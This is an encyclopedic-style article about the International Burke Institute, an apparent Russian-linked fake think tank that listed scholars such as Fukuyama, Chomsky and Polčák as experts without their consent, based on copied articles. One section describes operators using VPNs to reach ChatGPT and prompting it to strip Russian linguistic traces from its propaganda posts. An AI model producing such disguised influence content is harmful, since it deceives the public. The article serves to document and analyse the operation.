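# Scholars falsely listed as experts of the International Burke Institute

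## What the International Burke Institute was and how it was exposed

The International Burke Institute (IBI) was a self-described "expert community" that claimed to do independent research from an address in Tel Aviv. Its website, ibi.institute, carried articles and country reports about international politics, a ranking of countries by "true sovereignty", and a list of hundreds of supposed experts. The list included the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. It also included many less famous academics, several of whom have since said that they never had anything to do with the institute.

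OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) made the case public on 25 August 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had banned a group of accounts that very likely originated in Russia. It described the International Burke Institute (IBI), which those accounts promoted, as the apparent core of a covert influence operation. OpenAI defines an influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they are after. Under this definition, even a sound article by a real scholar can serve an influence operation, and IBI's website held many such articles.

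The falsehoods were mostly in the names. False affiliation means presenting a person or an organisation as an associate without their knowledge or consent. False authorship means publishing a text under the name of someone who did not write it. Either can happen without the other. Susan Aaronson, a professor of international affairs at George Washington University, wrote the article that IBI posted under her name, but she told Fortune that she had no association with the institute (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist, was credited with a paper on migration policy that three other people had written, which is false authorship. Specialists reserve the word "attribution" for a separate problem, identifying who runs an operation.

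### The website

IBI gave its experts individual pages. OpenAI reproduced Howell's page, which had her name, a photograph identical to one on a 2017 conference page, a supposed position at the Migration Policy Institute, and an article dated 21 January 2026. Articles like this one made up most of the scholarship on the site. Of the 36 that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

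In its country reports, by contrast, IBI wrote about politics in its own name, in a tone closer to a pamphlet than a policy paper. In the report on France, it wrote that ten years under Emmanuel Macron had left the country "opened like a safe with historical capital". In the report on Germany, it called for politicians whose first loyalty was to the German people and not to "corporate boards of directors in New York". Some reports compared two countries, such as one on Slovakia and Italy as "Hostage-Countries" of the European Union. OpenAI noted that the reports on single countries focused on critics of Russia's war in Ukraine.

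All of this relied on the Burke Sovereignty Index, IBI's own ranking. Czech journalist Šlerka (2026) calls it the institute's main product in the investigation *International Burke Institute*. The index scores nearly 200 countries in seven areas. *The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), a preprint posted in May 2026 on the American Political Science Association's server, lists them as political, economic, technological, informational, cultural, cognitive and military.

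The International Burke Institute gave a Tel Aviv mailing address, but Brandt pointed out in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it listed no founder or leader. A scholar who found her picture on the site would have had no named person to complain to.

### From registration to exposure

Someone registered the domain in February 2025, but very little seems to have happened for at least half a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and found that the site existed that February but had no content before October 2025. The articles in OpenAI's sample, however, are dated from September 2025 to May 2026. The archive saves pages only occasionally and could have missed the earliest articles, or whoever ran the site could have backdated them. Either way, IBI had been publishing for less than a year when OpenAI wrote about it, which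 is very young for an institute with hundreds of experts.

OpenAI's investigators found the IBI website through AI-generated social media posts they were looking into. They published their findings on Tuesday 25 August, describing the site as it stood on 17 July 2026, when it claimed both Fukuyama and Chomsky as experts. The French newspaper Le Monde ran an article based on those findings the same day, and IBI replied to the article the next day.

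Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed on 27 August, when Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) covered its new threat report. In Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the IBI network is one of nine short case studies of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the company's term for groups of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertisements, mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Some of the Instagram accounts were for invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees, whose AI-generated faces talked to the camera in short videos. Meta also accused the operators of posting fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic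 hosting platforms.

Fortune also published its report on 27 August, after reaching Aaronson by telephone. Jessica Brandt, who had earlier directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, published an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, on 3 September. IBI had listed at least three of CFR's current or former experts. Šlerka's investigation appeared in English on 8 October. It reported that a Czech law professor also had not known about being listed, and it drew on leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm.

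On 22 October, five days before an Israeli election, the independent Russian outlet The Insider published Lyndell and Aronov's (2026) *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, an investigation of the Kremlin's fake media and fake "expert centers" in Israel. Within hours, according to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026), the analysis and country rankings on the IBI website had been replaced by pictures of Ilya Gambashidze, the head of a Kremlin-linked disinformation operation, in boxer shorts, along with mock advertisements for his own brand of underwear.

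Much of this goes back to OpenAI's investigation. Meta found its network after OpenAI passed it information, and Le Monde, Fortune and Brandt all started from OpenAI's report. The reporters and the CFR added statements from the scholars themselves, which do not depend on OpenAI's findings. If a professor says she never joined IBI, her listing was false, whoever was running the ChatGPT accounts.

### What ChatGPT wrote, and what it did not

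OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the operators used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to connect from somewhere else. They wrote their prompts in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told the model to hide any linguistic clue that the writer was Russian.

The operation mainly produced publicity. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting articles on the IBI site, which OpenAI traced to X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some of the accounts that posted them used IBI's name and logo. Others appeared to belong to ordinary people, probably invented, and did little except share IBI articles. The operators also had ChatGPT write replies to real Substack users on many subjects. They posted these from the IBI account, and the replies typically went on to ask the user to follow IBI's channel.

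Some of the work had less to do with the institute. One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which routinely attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government and argued for better relations with Russia. Another had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked it for summaries in Russian of their activity. A few of the channels occasionally shared IBI's posts. One of them, American Observer, posed as an American outlet and promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

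ChatGPT is not known to have played any other part in the affair. OpenAI states that its models generated neither the articles on the site nor the country reports. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is also the only party that can check. There is good outside evidence for its claim about the articles, because most of those sampled had identifiable originals by human authors.

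Several accounts of the case nevertheless give ChatGPT a larger role. *OpenAI חשפה* (Ginzburg, 2026), a Hebrew article published on the Israeli news site ynet the day after OpenAI's report, has a headline to the effect that Russia created an "Israeli" research institute with ChatGPT. *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*, published in ynet's English edition, Ynetnews, says the operators used ChatGPT to draft "comments and articles". Even the summary line above Brandt's analysis says they used it "to build a credible-looking research institute", although Brandt herself describes only social media posts. These versions are wrong, or at best go well beyond anything OpenAI found. The operators used ChatGPT to advertise the institute, but there is no evidence that they used it to write the institute's research.

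OpenAI can only speak for its own models, though, and other AI tools may well have been used. Meta reports that the network supported its invented personas with AI-generated material such as biographies, research articles and graphics, but does not name the model. That material belonged to fictitious people, not to the real scholars whose names IBI put on articles. On the evidence so far, somebody copied human work for those articles and put the scholars' names and photographs next to it, rather than using a chatbot to imitate their writing.

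### The "Svetofor coalition"

Some of the text on the site was not copied. One such article, about Germany, referred to the "Svetofor coalition", meaning the coalition of social democrats, liberals and greens. Germans called it the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, because the parties' colours are red, yellow and green. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and an English or German writer would be unlikely to use it. OpenAI concluded that the phrase probably came from a machine translation of a Slavic-language text. The software may have left the word untranslated because the capital letter made it look like a name.

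The inference is sound, but it concerns only the language of a draft. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, so the phrase alone would fit a small, careless Israeli outfit about as well as a Russian one. It is stronger evidence when combined with the Russian prompts and the VPNs. It also fits OpenAI's account of who wrote what. The operators had told ChatGPT to remove this kind of trace from their posts, and a text treated the same way would probably not have kept its *svetofor*.

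### How far OpenAI's findings go

OpenAI qualified its findings, saying that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia and that IBI "appeared" to be the core of the operation. The company had disrupted the promotion of the website but had less insight into the people who filled the site. It also found online traces of a handful of real individuals in Israel who may have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how they, the institute and the operators in Russia were related.

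Evidence that people in Russia promoted IBI does not establish that people in Russia created it. Ynetnews reported that the evidence pointed to a Russian campaign that used and promoted the institute, but did not conclusively prove that Moscow had created and controlled all of it. Meta went further, calling IBI a "fabricated think tank" and describing its creation as the operation's central tactic. Meta's own account data may support this, but its two-paragraph published case study does not present that evidence.

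OpenAI published screenshots of posts and web pages but not the prompts or account records, so outsiders cannot verify its claims about Russian prompts and VPNs. Anyone with a search engine can check the claims about the website, and the reporters who did so mostly found that they were accurate.

### The institute's reply

IBI answered on 26 August in an unsigned statement addressed to Le Monde, not OpenAI. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* quotes it at some length. The institute "strongly rejects" its portrayal as a "real-fake Israeli think tank" with an implied link to foreign information operations. IBI said that it operates in Israel, publishes original research, and keeps an open-access library of significant works by scholars of sovereignty "with full source attribution". It said it chose Tel Aviv deliberately because Israel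 offered "a natural setting for independent thought". In a passage that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, IBI also said that third parties' use or citation of its publications, name or index does not in itself prove "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose".

The last point would be a reasonable answer if the banned accounts had only shared links to IBI. A Russian operation might like an Israeli institute's rankings and promote it without ever having contacted it. But some of the posts that ChatGPT wrote for the accounts were published under IBI's own name and logo, and the replies on Substack came from the IBI account, which a third party would not normally have access to. IBI would need to argue that these accounts were impostors, or that someone in Russia was handling its publicity for innocent reasons.

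The library defence is weaker. It could explain why the site was full of other people's articles, but not why IBI credited a migration paper to Howell, a food scientist. That error also makes "full source attribution" an inaccurate description of the collection. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that after OpenAI pointed out the error, the site replaced Howell's name with that of Kate Hooper, who co-wrote the paper. Libraries also don't ordinarily list the people whose work they hold as their own experts.

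IBI's statement did not address its claimed partnerships, although UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, had denied being a partner institution. Brandt pointed out this omission in September, when the UNICEF claim was still on the website and the institute was still posting.

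## Famous and deceased scholars on the list

Most of the people IBI listed were little known outside their fields, but an ordinary visitor might have recognised a few, including Fukuyama and Chomsky. Quiroz-Gutierrez also found two eminent scholars on the list, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, who had died before IBI existed.

There is no reliable report of a denial from any of the four. Avineri and Jiang are dead, and their dates of death make a denial unnecessary. The claim that Fukuyama and Chomsky never agreed is inferred from how IBI treated other people on its list.

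### What Fukuyama's and Chomsky's names could signal

Fukuyama is an American political scientist at Stanford University. His most famous book, *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. His later work is closer to IBI's subject. *State-Building* (2004) argued that weak states had become a source of many of the world's worst problems, and distinguished how much a state tries to do from how well it can do it. *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) asks why some countries developed competent bureaucracies, the rule of law and accountable governments while others did not.

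IBI also claimed to look past a state's formal status to what it could do. Rachel Avraham, writing as one of the institute's experts, says in the opinion piece *Behind the rhetoric of sovereignty* that sovereignty exists "not as a declaration, but as a capacity". A reader of *State-Building* could easily have believed that its author was interested in such a project.

It is much harder to believe that Fukuyama would have supported the operation's politics. In March 2022, about two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he predicted in the magazine *American Purpose* that Russia was heading for outright defeat, and he has sided with Ukraine throughout the war. *Francis Fukuyama* (2025), his profile page at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, mentions a visit by a delegation of NATO parliamentarians, whose questions about the war he and other Stanford scholars answered. His name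 would therefore have been most useful with readers who distrust Russian propaganda, since they would not expect him to be associated with it.

Chomsky, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changed the study of language in the 1950s and later also became famous as a political writer. IIRE's *Noam Chomsky* (2016), a short biography from an educational institute in Amsterdam, highlights his criticism of American foreign policy, the War on Terror and the influence of the media. In his main book on the state, *Failed States* (2006), he argued that the label American officials used for other countries fitted the United States, because it ignored international law and claimed a right to intervene wherever it liked.

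In a March 2022 interview, Chomsky called the Russian invasion of Ukraine a major war crime, comparable to the American invasion of Iraq and to the German and Soviet invasion of Poland in 1939. He also held that NATO expansion had provoked Russia, and he pressed for a negotiated settlement. People tend to quote these latter views separately from his condemnation of the invasion. They are fairly close to what the operation was publishing on its channels, so a visitor who remembered only them would have found his presence at IBI quite natural.

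Fukuyama and Chomsky agree about very little, so a list with both of them makes IBI look like an institute without a party line. IBI described itself this way in its reply to Le Monde, which The Jerusalem Post quotes, claiming to bring together people from different "cultural backgrounds, and professional traditions". The operators may not have planned this effect, and might have just picked the most famous living people they could think of who had written about politics.

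### Whether either of them agreed

Neither man responded immediately when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked for comment in August. In October, Šlerka reported that neither had officially commented.

One article reports a denial. On 26 August, Olga Bozhkova wrote for Israelinfo, a Russian-language Israeli news site, that UNICEF and the researchers she had named, including Fukuyama and Chomsky, had confirmed that they never worked with IBI. She also lists Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state, among the supposed experts and partners. But she quotes neither scholar and does not say whom they told. If both had denied it by then, it would be odd that Fortune was still waiting for an answer a day later, and odder that a Czech investigative reporter missed the denials in October. Most likely, someone retelling UNICEF's well-documented denial mistakenly extended it to the others named in the same sentence.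 The article is not enough evidence to say that Fukuyama or Chomsky has denied a connection.

Their silence is weak evidence either way. Fukuyama had at most two days to respond between OpenAI's report and Fortune's article, and a well-known professor who has never heard of an institute has little reason to rush out a statement about it.

The evidence that famous scholars such as Fukuyama did not agree to be listed comes from the other listings. According to Brandt, the Council on Foreign Relations experts on the list had never heard of IBI. This suggests that nobody asked them, since they might have remembered the name even if they had declined or ignored an invitation. Other professors also said they had nothing to do with the institute, and the two dead men cannot have been asked. Whoever compiled the list seems to have added ordinary academics without asking them, and probably did not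 ask Fukuyama either.

This argument has two problems. First, the list mixed people who had agreed to be on it with people who had not. Avraham writes of "my work within the International Burke Institute", so at least one person used the title of IBI expert willingly, and being listed does not show whether someone agreed. Reporters have asked only a small number of the hundreds of people listed, and they had good reason to begin with those who looked out of place. Second, famous people are a special case. Someone building a fake institute might list a hundred obscure people without asking and still try to recruit one real celebrity, who could give an interview or a lecture. Fukuyama has many affiliations and could conceivably have agreed to some vague request by email.

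If Fukuyama had agreed, though, IBI would have had every reason to say so, because after OpenAI's report it badly needed a respectable person to vouch for it. A friendly email from him would have helped it more than its statement did. In the passages that The Jerusalem Post and Quiroz-Gutierrez quote from that statement, IBI does not claim that any famous scholar had joined. It defends itself by saying that it keeps a library, which would be an odd defense if the scholars had given their permission.

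Chomsky's health also makes it very hard to picture him taking up work as an expert for a new institute. He had a massive stroke in June 2023, 20 months before IBI's domain was registered. A year later he was in hospital in São Paulo, and his wife, Valeria, told the Brazilian newspaper Folha de São Paulo that he had difficulty speaking and that the right side of his body was numb, but that he followed the news. He was 96 when the domain was registered and 97 when OpenAI saw his name there. He may still have been able to consent, since he could follow the news and people sometimes recover speech after a stroke. But his health is enough to explain his silence since August.

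Fukuyama very likely did not consent to being listed, and Chomsky almost certainly did not, but a statement from Fukuyama would be stronger evidence than this reasoning.

### Avineri and Jiang

Avineri taught political science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and was director-general of Israel's foreign ministry in the 1970s. He wrote *Hegel's Theory of the Modern State* (1972) and a standard history of Zionist thought. This background made his name very well suited to an institute that wanted to look Israeli and claimed to study sovereignty.

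Quiroz-Gutierrez gives Jiang's name without saying who he was, and the name is common in China. The person who fits is the jurist Jiang Ping, a former president of the China University of Political Science and Law who helped draft much of the country's modern civil law. He lost the presidency after supporting the student protesters of 1989 and kept advocating the rule of law for the rest of his life.

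Avineri died at the end of November 2023, aged 90, and Jiang in December 2023, aged 92. IBI's domain was registered more than a year later, on 22 February 2025, according to Šlerka, who found that it still showed only a placeholder page that July. The institute registered as a non-profit organisation in Israel the same month, according to The Insider.

By February 2025, Avineri had already been dead for almost 15 months and Jiang for 14, so neither could have agreed to become an expert of an institute that did not yet exist when they died.

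These two listings could be genuine only if IBI was recruiting experts in 2023, more than a year before it had a web address and about a year and a half before it had a legal form. An institute can exist before its website does, but IBI's own people do not seem to claim that it was recruiting that early. Avraham wrote that IBI's teams had been working on the sovereignty index "over the past year" and would present the full list that December. The index was already public by May 2026, so she must have meant December 2025, and the year of work she described would have begun around the end of 2024 at the earliest. Avineri and Jiang had both been dead for about a year by then.

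Permission from their families would do little to justify listing them either. Heirs can let someone reprint an essay, but they cannot appoint a dead person to an expert community. Real institutes do keep deceased fellows on their websites, sometimes for many years, but those people became fellows while they were alive.

The listings of Avineri and Jiang are in one respect better evidence than a denial. A scholar who had carelessly said yes to IBI in 2025 would have been embarrassed in August 2026 and might have preferred to forget about it. There is no particular reason to suspect this of anyone who has spoken up, but a skeptical reader could still raise the possibility. That doubt doesn't apply to Avineri or Jiang, because their cases depend only on dates and on their names appearing on the site.

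The entries for Avineri and Jiang also suggest that IBI may not have contacted people before listing them. Both men were dead, so a letter to either would have gone unanswered, or a relative or colleague would have explained why. Someone copying names and biographies from old web pages could easily have missed their deaths.

### A library of authors or a list of experts

IBI could best reply that "expert" means only an author whose work is in the library it claims to keep. If so, the deaths of Avineri and Jiang would not show that it did anything improper, since libraries hold works by dead authors and don't need an author's agreement to list them in the catalogue. IBI might still have needed permission to copy the texts, but that is a question of copyright, not false affiliation.

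TIM press' *Francis Fukuyama*, a page on a Croatian publisher's site, gives a short biography and names some of his books, without suggesting that he works for the publisher. The Carnegie Endowment's *Francis Fukuyama*, however, appears under the heading "Experts", and he does have a position there, as a nonresident scholar in the think tank's Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program. The page also gives his posts at Stanford. It is normal for a research institute to list as its expert someone whose main job is elsewhere, so a visitor to IBI's site would have seen nothing strange in a Stanford professor on the list, or in a page that named another employer.

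The evidence about IBI's own labels mostly goes against the library defence. OpenAI calls Kate Howell's entry an "author page", the description that suits IBI best, but this is OpenAI's caption and not necessarily a heading on the site. In the same report, OpenAI says that the website claimed "world-class experts" and describes the copied articles as linked to experts. Šlerka links to the entry for the Czech law professor Radim Polčák, and the entry's web address puts him in a section called "experts".

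Šlerka reports that IBI claimed more than 100 of its experts, from 50 countries, had worked on the sovereignty index. Having an old article in a library does not amount to working on an index. Avraham, who calls herself "an expert of the International Burke Institute", also uses the word for someone who takes part in the institute's research and programmes. If IBI meant something different by "expert" for Chomsky, it would have needed to tell visitors.

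The institute evidently knew the difference between experts and authors, since it lists them separately in the statement that The Jerusalem Post quotes, which says that it brings together "researchers, experts, journalists, and authors".

The reporters and analysts who looked at the site took the list to mean affiliation. The Jerusalem Post described a think tank claiming "dozens of experts publishing research on its website". Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote of contributors, and Brandt of a "roster of affiliates". All of them had read OpenAI's report first and may have picked up its reading, so a visitor who hadn't read it might have understood the list differently. Still, none of them took the list for a library catalogue, even though they had been warned that the site was deceptive.

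OpenAI published a screenshot of Howell's page but not of Fukuyama's or Chomsky's. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls Avineri and Jiang "experts" but does not describe their pages. One of the four pages not shown or described may have carried a note that the scholar had no connection with IBI. If so, the institute would have had strong reason to point to it in August. A library that wanted to avoid the misunderstanding could have put the same note on every page.

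## Researchers who said they had no connection

At least five living people on IBI's list have denied any connection with the institute. They are Susan Aaronson, the Czech law professor Radim Polčák, and at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The denials came out separately through Fortune, the CFR and the Czech newsroom Investigace.cz.

### Susan Aaronson

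Aaronson helps lead TRAILS, an American research institute for trustworthy AI. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, IBI listed her as an expert and posted an article of hers with a download link. She had written it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. When he reached her by phone, she denied any association with IBI and called the situation "disturbing".

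IBI had therefore credited the right author but claimed a false affiliation, which a visitor would have found much harder to notice than an invented expert. A few minutes of searching is often enough to raise doubts about an invented expert, who has no university page, co-authors or earlier work, and whose photograph may be AI-generated, as with the fake analysts Meta found on Instagram. The same searches for Aaronson would have turned up a real university professor and her article at CIGI. A careful visitor might well have trusted IBI more after checking, because everything that was easy to look up was true.

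The false part, that she worked with IBI, is hard to check from outside. The institute's absence from her own biography would prove little, because professors often leave out minor affiliations and university web pages can be years out of date. CIGI published the article first, but that isn't proof either, since think tanks sometimes repost work that their experts did elsewhere. The only reliable check is to ask her. Kate Howell's entry was easier to check, because one search would have shown that the supposed migration expert was a food scientist.

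Using real people is riskier for whoever compiles such a list than inventing them, because real people can object if they find out.

Aaronson's listing also fits IBI's library defence better than most, since a correctly credited paper with a download link is something a library would offer. Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't say whether the page named CIGI as the original publisher. If it did, IBI could say it had credited its source properly, and Aaronson could object only to IBI calling her an expert, which a library doesn't need to do.

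IBI created much the same kind of listing when it put Kate Hooper's name on Howell's page. The attribution was now more accurate, but there is no sign that IBI asked Hooper. She had not replied to Fortune when it published its article, so her case doesn't count as a denial.

### The Council on Foreign Relations experts

Brandt writes that IBI's "roster of affiliates" included at least three current and former CFR experts, none of whom had ever heard of IBI. She doesn't name or quote them, or explain how they learned about their listings. Šlerka, who repeats her finding a month later, doesn't name them either.

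This makes the CFR both a victim of the operation and the publisher of an analysis of it. Brandt is a senior fellow there and could ask her colleagues directly, while an outside reporter might have waited days for an answer. But the CFR would have been embarrassed if one of its experts had turned out to be working with IBI, and readers have only Brandt's word that none of them was. A note under the article says that it represents only the author's views, so its denial is not an official CFR statement.

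There is still little reason to doubt her. If a CFR expert had accepted an invitation by email, IBI could have produced that email, as with Fukuyama. It would have been foolish of Brandt to risk that over a remark in brackets that the article didn't need.

Her wording also rules out more than Aaronson's. Someone who had ignored an institute's invitation, or even let it repost an article, could truthfully say that she was not associated with it, but not that she had never heard of it.

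The three cases are probably not independent, though. Think tanks publish their experts' names, photographs and biographies online, and someone looking for names could have taken several from the CFR's site at once. There may also be more cases, since Brandt says "at least". A think tank as old as the CFR has many former experts, and she doesn't say that anyone compared all of them with IBI's list.

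### Radim Polčák

Polčák is a vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno and works on information technology law. He was a plausible choice, since IBI claimed to measure technological and informational sovereignty. He knew nothing about his listing until Investigace.cz contacted him. In the Czech version of his article, published on 7 October, Šlerka quotes Polčák as saying that he had no idea what it was about and had nothing to do with them.

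Polčák's denial is the most complete of those published. He said under his own name and in his own words that he didn't know about the institute's claim and had no connection with it, two points that the other denials cover separately. Šlerka also says how he found out and links to the entry on IBI's site.

Šlerka goes a little too far when he gives the CFR experts as his first example of people who don't know that they are among the 100 or more experts IBI credited with work on its sovereignty index. IBI listed hundreds of people, so the CFR experts and Polčák may not have been among those it credited with work on the index. IBI certainly presented them as its experts, but there is no public evidence that it credited any of them with scoring countries.

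The table lists the known denials. It leaves out organisations such as the World Bank, which told The Insider it had never worked with IBI.

| Who | What the site claimed | What was true | How they found out | Where the denial appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Aaronson, George Washington University | She was an expert, and had written an article on the site | She wrote the article for CIGI and had no association with IBI | Probably from Fortune | Quiroz-Gutierrez in Fortune, 27 August 2026 |
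| At least three current and former CFR experts, unnamed | They were affiliates | None had heard of IBI | Not stated | Brandt for the CFR, 3 September 2026 |
| Radim Polčák, Masaryk University | He was an expert | He had nothing to do with IBI | Investigace.cz contacted him | Šlerka in Investigace.cz, 7 October 2026 |

Aaronson's row includes "probably" because Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that one listed author didn't know the site was using her name until Fortune contacted her, but doesn't name her. It was most likely Aaronson, since she is the only listed woman he quotes. If it was somebody else, IBI listed at least one more woman without her knowledge.

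These people work in the United States and the Czech Republic. There may well be more denials in other languages, since IBI claimed to have experts from 50 countries and reporters in France, Israel and elsewhere have also looked into it. Later reports don't always add new cases. CRC's *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026), a blog post from a research group that studies online influence operations, includes "falsely listing experts" among IBI's methods. That description is fair, but the post names none of the experts, so it shouldn't count as further evidence.

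IBI does not seem to have challenged any of the denials. According to CRC, the institute published a statement on 29 October, two months after Aaronson's denial and three weeks after Polčák's. The statement was about the hacking of the website, which the institute called a crime under Israeli law.

### How long a false listing can last

Nobody in the table is known to have discovered the listing on their own. A reporter told Polčák and probably Aaronson about it, and the CFR experts may have heard from Brandt or a colleague.

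This is not very surprising, since a website doesn't have to notify people before putting up a page about them, and IBI had an obvious reason not to. Few people regularly search for their own names, and a professor who did might find hundreds of results. If Aaronson had come across the IBI page, she might have taken it for another copy of an article she had written. She would have been more likely to notice an entry that credited her with someone else's work. Accurate details therefore make a false listing harder for both scholars and visitors to notice.

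Šlerka writes that IBI became really active only in late summer 2025, so Aaronson could have been listed for up to about a year when Fortune published her denial, and Polčák for up to a little over a year when he gave his. The reports don't include the date when IBI added either name, which could have been only a few weeks before the denials. Both scholars learned of their listings when a reporter asked about them, and the listings might otherwise have gone unnoticed for as long as the site stayed up.

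Polčák's case suggests that even international news coverage may do little to alert scholars that they have been listed. Investigace.cz published its article six weeks after OpenAI's report, and by then Le Monde, Fortune and The Jerusalem Post had all written about the institute. Polčák still didn't know, even though he is a senior official at a large university that presumably has staff who follow the news about it. IBI kept posting new material, so it may have added him after August. If it didn't, his name stayed on a website that OpenAI had publicly linked to Russia without anyone telling him.

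One reason is that OpenAI published only a few of the names. Its report identifies Fukuyama, Chomsky and Howell, and describes an unnamed professor at the University of Nottingham. It doesn't mention Aaronson, Polčák or the CFR. A listed scholar could have read the whole report without thinking to check IBI's website.

Whether scholars found out they had been listed depended a good deal on whether a reporter happened to pick their names. Šlerka, a Czech journalist, reported on a Czech professor, and Fortune, an American magazine, reached an American one. Listed scholars in countries where no newsroom covered the story were much less likely to be contacted.

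This evidence is biased because reporters can interview only people who are still listed. If a scholar had noticed her name in the spring of 2026 and complained, and IBI had taken her page down, she would not appear in OpenAI's report or in any article. Some scholars may therefore have caught their listings early. The known cases show that a false listing can last until a reporter calls, but not how often that happens.

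### How much of the list anyone has checked

IBI listed hundreds of experts, so at least 200. The five people who denied a connection make up at most 2.5 percent of the list. Adding Avineri and Jiang, whose dates of death rule out their consent, brings the total to seven, or at most 3.5 percent. OpenAI showed that other people wrote the articles under the names of Howell and the professor at Nottingham, but it doesn't quote either of them about whether they had any link with IBI.

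All five people in the table denied a connection, but five is too few to conclude that almost everyone else on the list would too. If half of the people on the list had agreed to be there, five people picked at random would all deny it only about 3 percent of the time, so it is unlikely that half had agreed. But if a fifth had agreed, which would be 40 people on a list of 200, five denials in a row would happen about a third of the time. Someone probably took the three CFR experts' names from the same place. If they count as one case, the evidence is weaker still, because three denials in a row would happen one time in eight even if half of the list had agreed.

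Denials are probably more common among the published answers than they would be across the whole list, because the five were not a random sample. The reporters had reasons to start with people who looked out of place, and someone who had knowingly worked with IBI would have had a good reason not to return the call.

Some experts did help the institute. *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026), from the central European investigative outlet VSquare, reports that real experts and media outlets promoted the institute's content, and Avraham wrote openly as one of its experts. It would be unfair to assume that everyone listed collaborated, but the known denials don't show that everyone was a victim.

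The best evidence about the rest of the list is indirect. Nearly all the articles that OpenAI sampled were copies, which suggests that most of the expert pages were made in roughly the same way as Aaronson's or Howell's, by finding a text and attaching it to a name. But OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the articles or how many experts they covered, and a real member could have let IBI repost an old paper. The sample is good evidence that the institute's experts wrote very little for it, but weaker evidence that they never agreed to join.

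A newsroom could get a much better answer by emailing everyone on the list. Most academics have a public email address, and sending a few hundred messages would not take long. Neither OpenAI nor Fortune reports having tried this.

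## Copied articles and wrong or invented authors

IBI's website linked its experts to articles. OpenAI reviewed 36 of these articles, dated between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some of the originals were years old, so their authors could not have written them for IBI.

### What the sample can show

Of the 36 articles in the sample, 34 are copies, or 94 percent. If OpenAI had drawn the articles at random, the true share of copies among all the experts' articles would probably lie between 82 and 98 percent. This range is a 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for percentages from small samples.

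OpenAI doesn't say that the sample was random. If its investigators started with articles that looked out of place, the true share could be lower than the interval suggests. Within the sample, 34 is a minimum. The other two articles may be original, or copies of texts that are not online or that someone translated first.

The 94 percent figure also covers only articles linked to experts. It leaves out the country reports, which IBI seems to have produced itself, so it is not the share of the whole website that was copied.

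### How many articles had the wrong author

Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that all 34 were real academic articles misattributed to other authors. OpenAI says only that some of the 34 were years old and that "others were attributed to the wrong authors", without giving a number. Its report also says that IBI's copying "sometimes" came with false attribution. Like Quiroz-Gutierrez, Brandt links copying with misattribution, describing much of the academic work on the site as apparently "copied and misattributed".

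OpenAI describes only two articles with the wrong author. Fortune describes one with the right author, Susan Aaronson, but it's not known whether her article was among the 36.

OpenAI's use of "sometimes" suggests that most copies kept their real authors. Entries like Aaronson's, which are harder to notice, were therefore probably more common than entries like Howell's.

### The food scientist and the migration brief

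The migration article on Kate Howell's page was copied from *Migration Governance in Unsettled Times*, a policy brief by Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper. The Migration Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, published the brief in April 2025. IBI dated the article 21 January 2026 and gave the Migration Policy Institute as Howell's employer. The photograph did show Howell, but she works at the University of Melbourne.

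IBI had mixed up two people. The name and face were Howell's, but the employer and article fit Hooper, who leads the Migration Policy Institute's international work on labour migration, according to its staff profile *Kate Hooper*.

The similar names are the most likely explanation. Both women are called Kate, and both surnames have six letters and begin with "Ho". Someone could have written down "Howell" instead of "Hooper", searched for a photograph of Kate Howell, and used the first one that showed an academic. Software that filled in the pages could have made the same mistake if it accepted the nearest match to a name without checking the person's field.

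OpenAI thinks IBI's copying suggests a desire to fill its website with authentic content while obscuring the source. That may be true of the site as a whole, but it doesn't fit Howell's page very well. Anyone trying to hide that a paper came from the Migration Policy Institute would be unlikely to list the institute as its author's employer, since a suspicious reader would look there first. Many migration scholars' names would also have been more convincing than a food scientist's. When IBI later changed the name on the article, it chose Hooper out of the three real authors, which also fits a mix-up between the two Kates.

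Similar names do not explain why Benton and Banulescu-Bogdan were missing. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions only Hooper when describing the new credit, so the other two were probably still missing after the correction. Similar names also do not explain the date, which made a nine-month-old brief look new. IBI may have used the day it posted the article, as many websites do, but a reader could not have known that.

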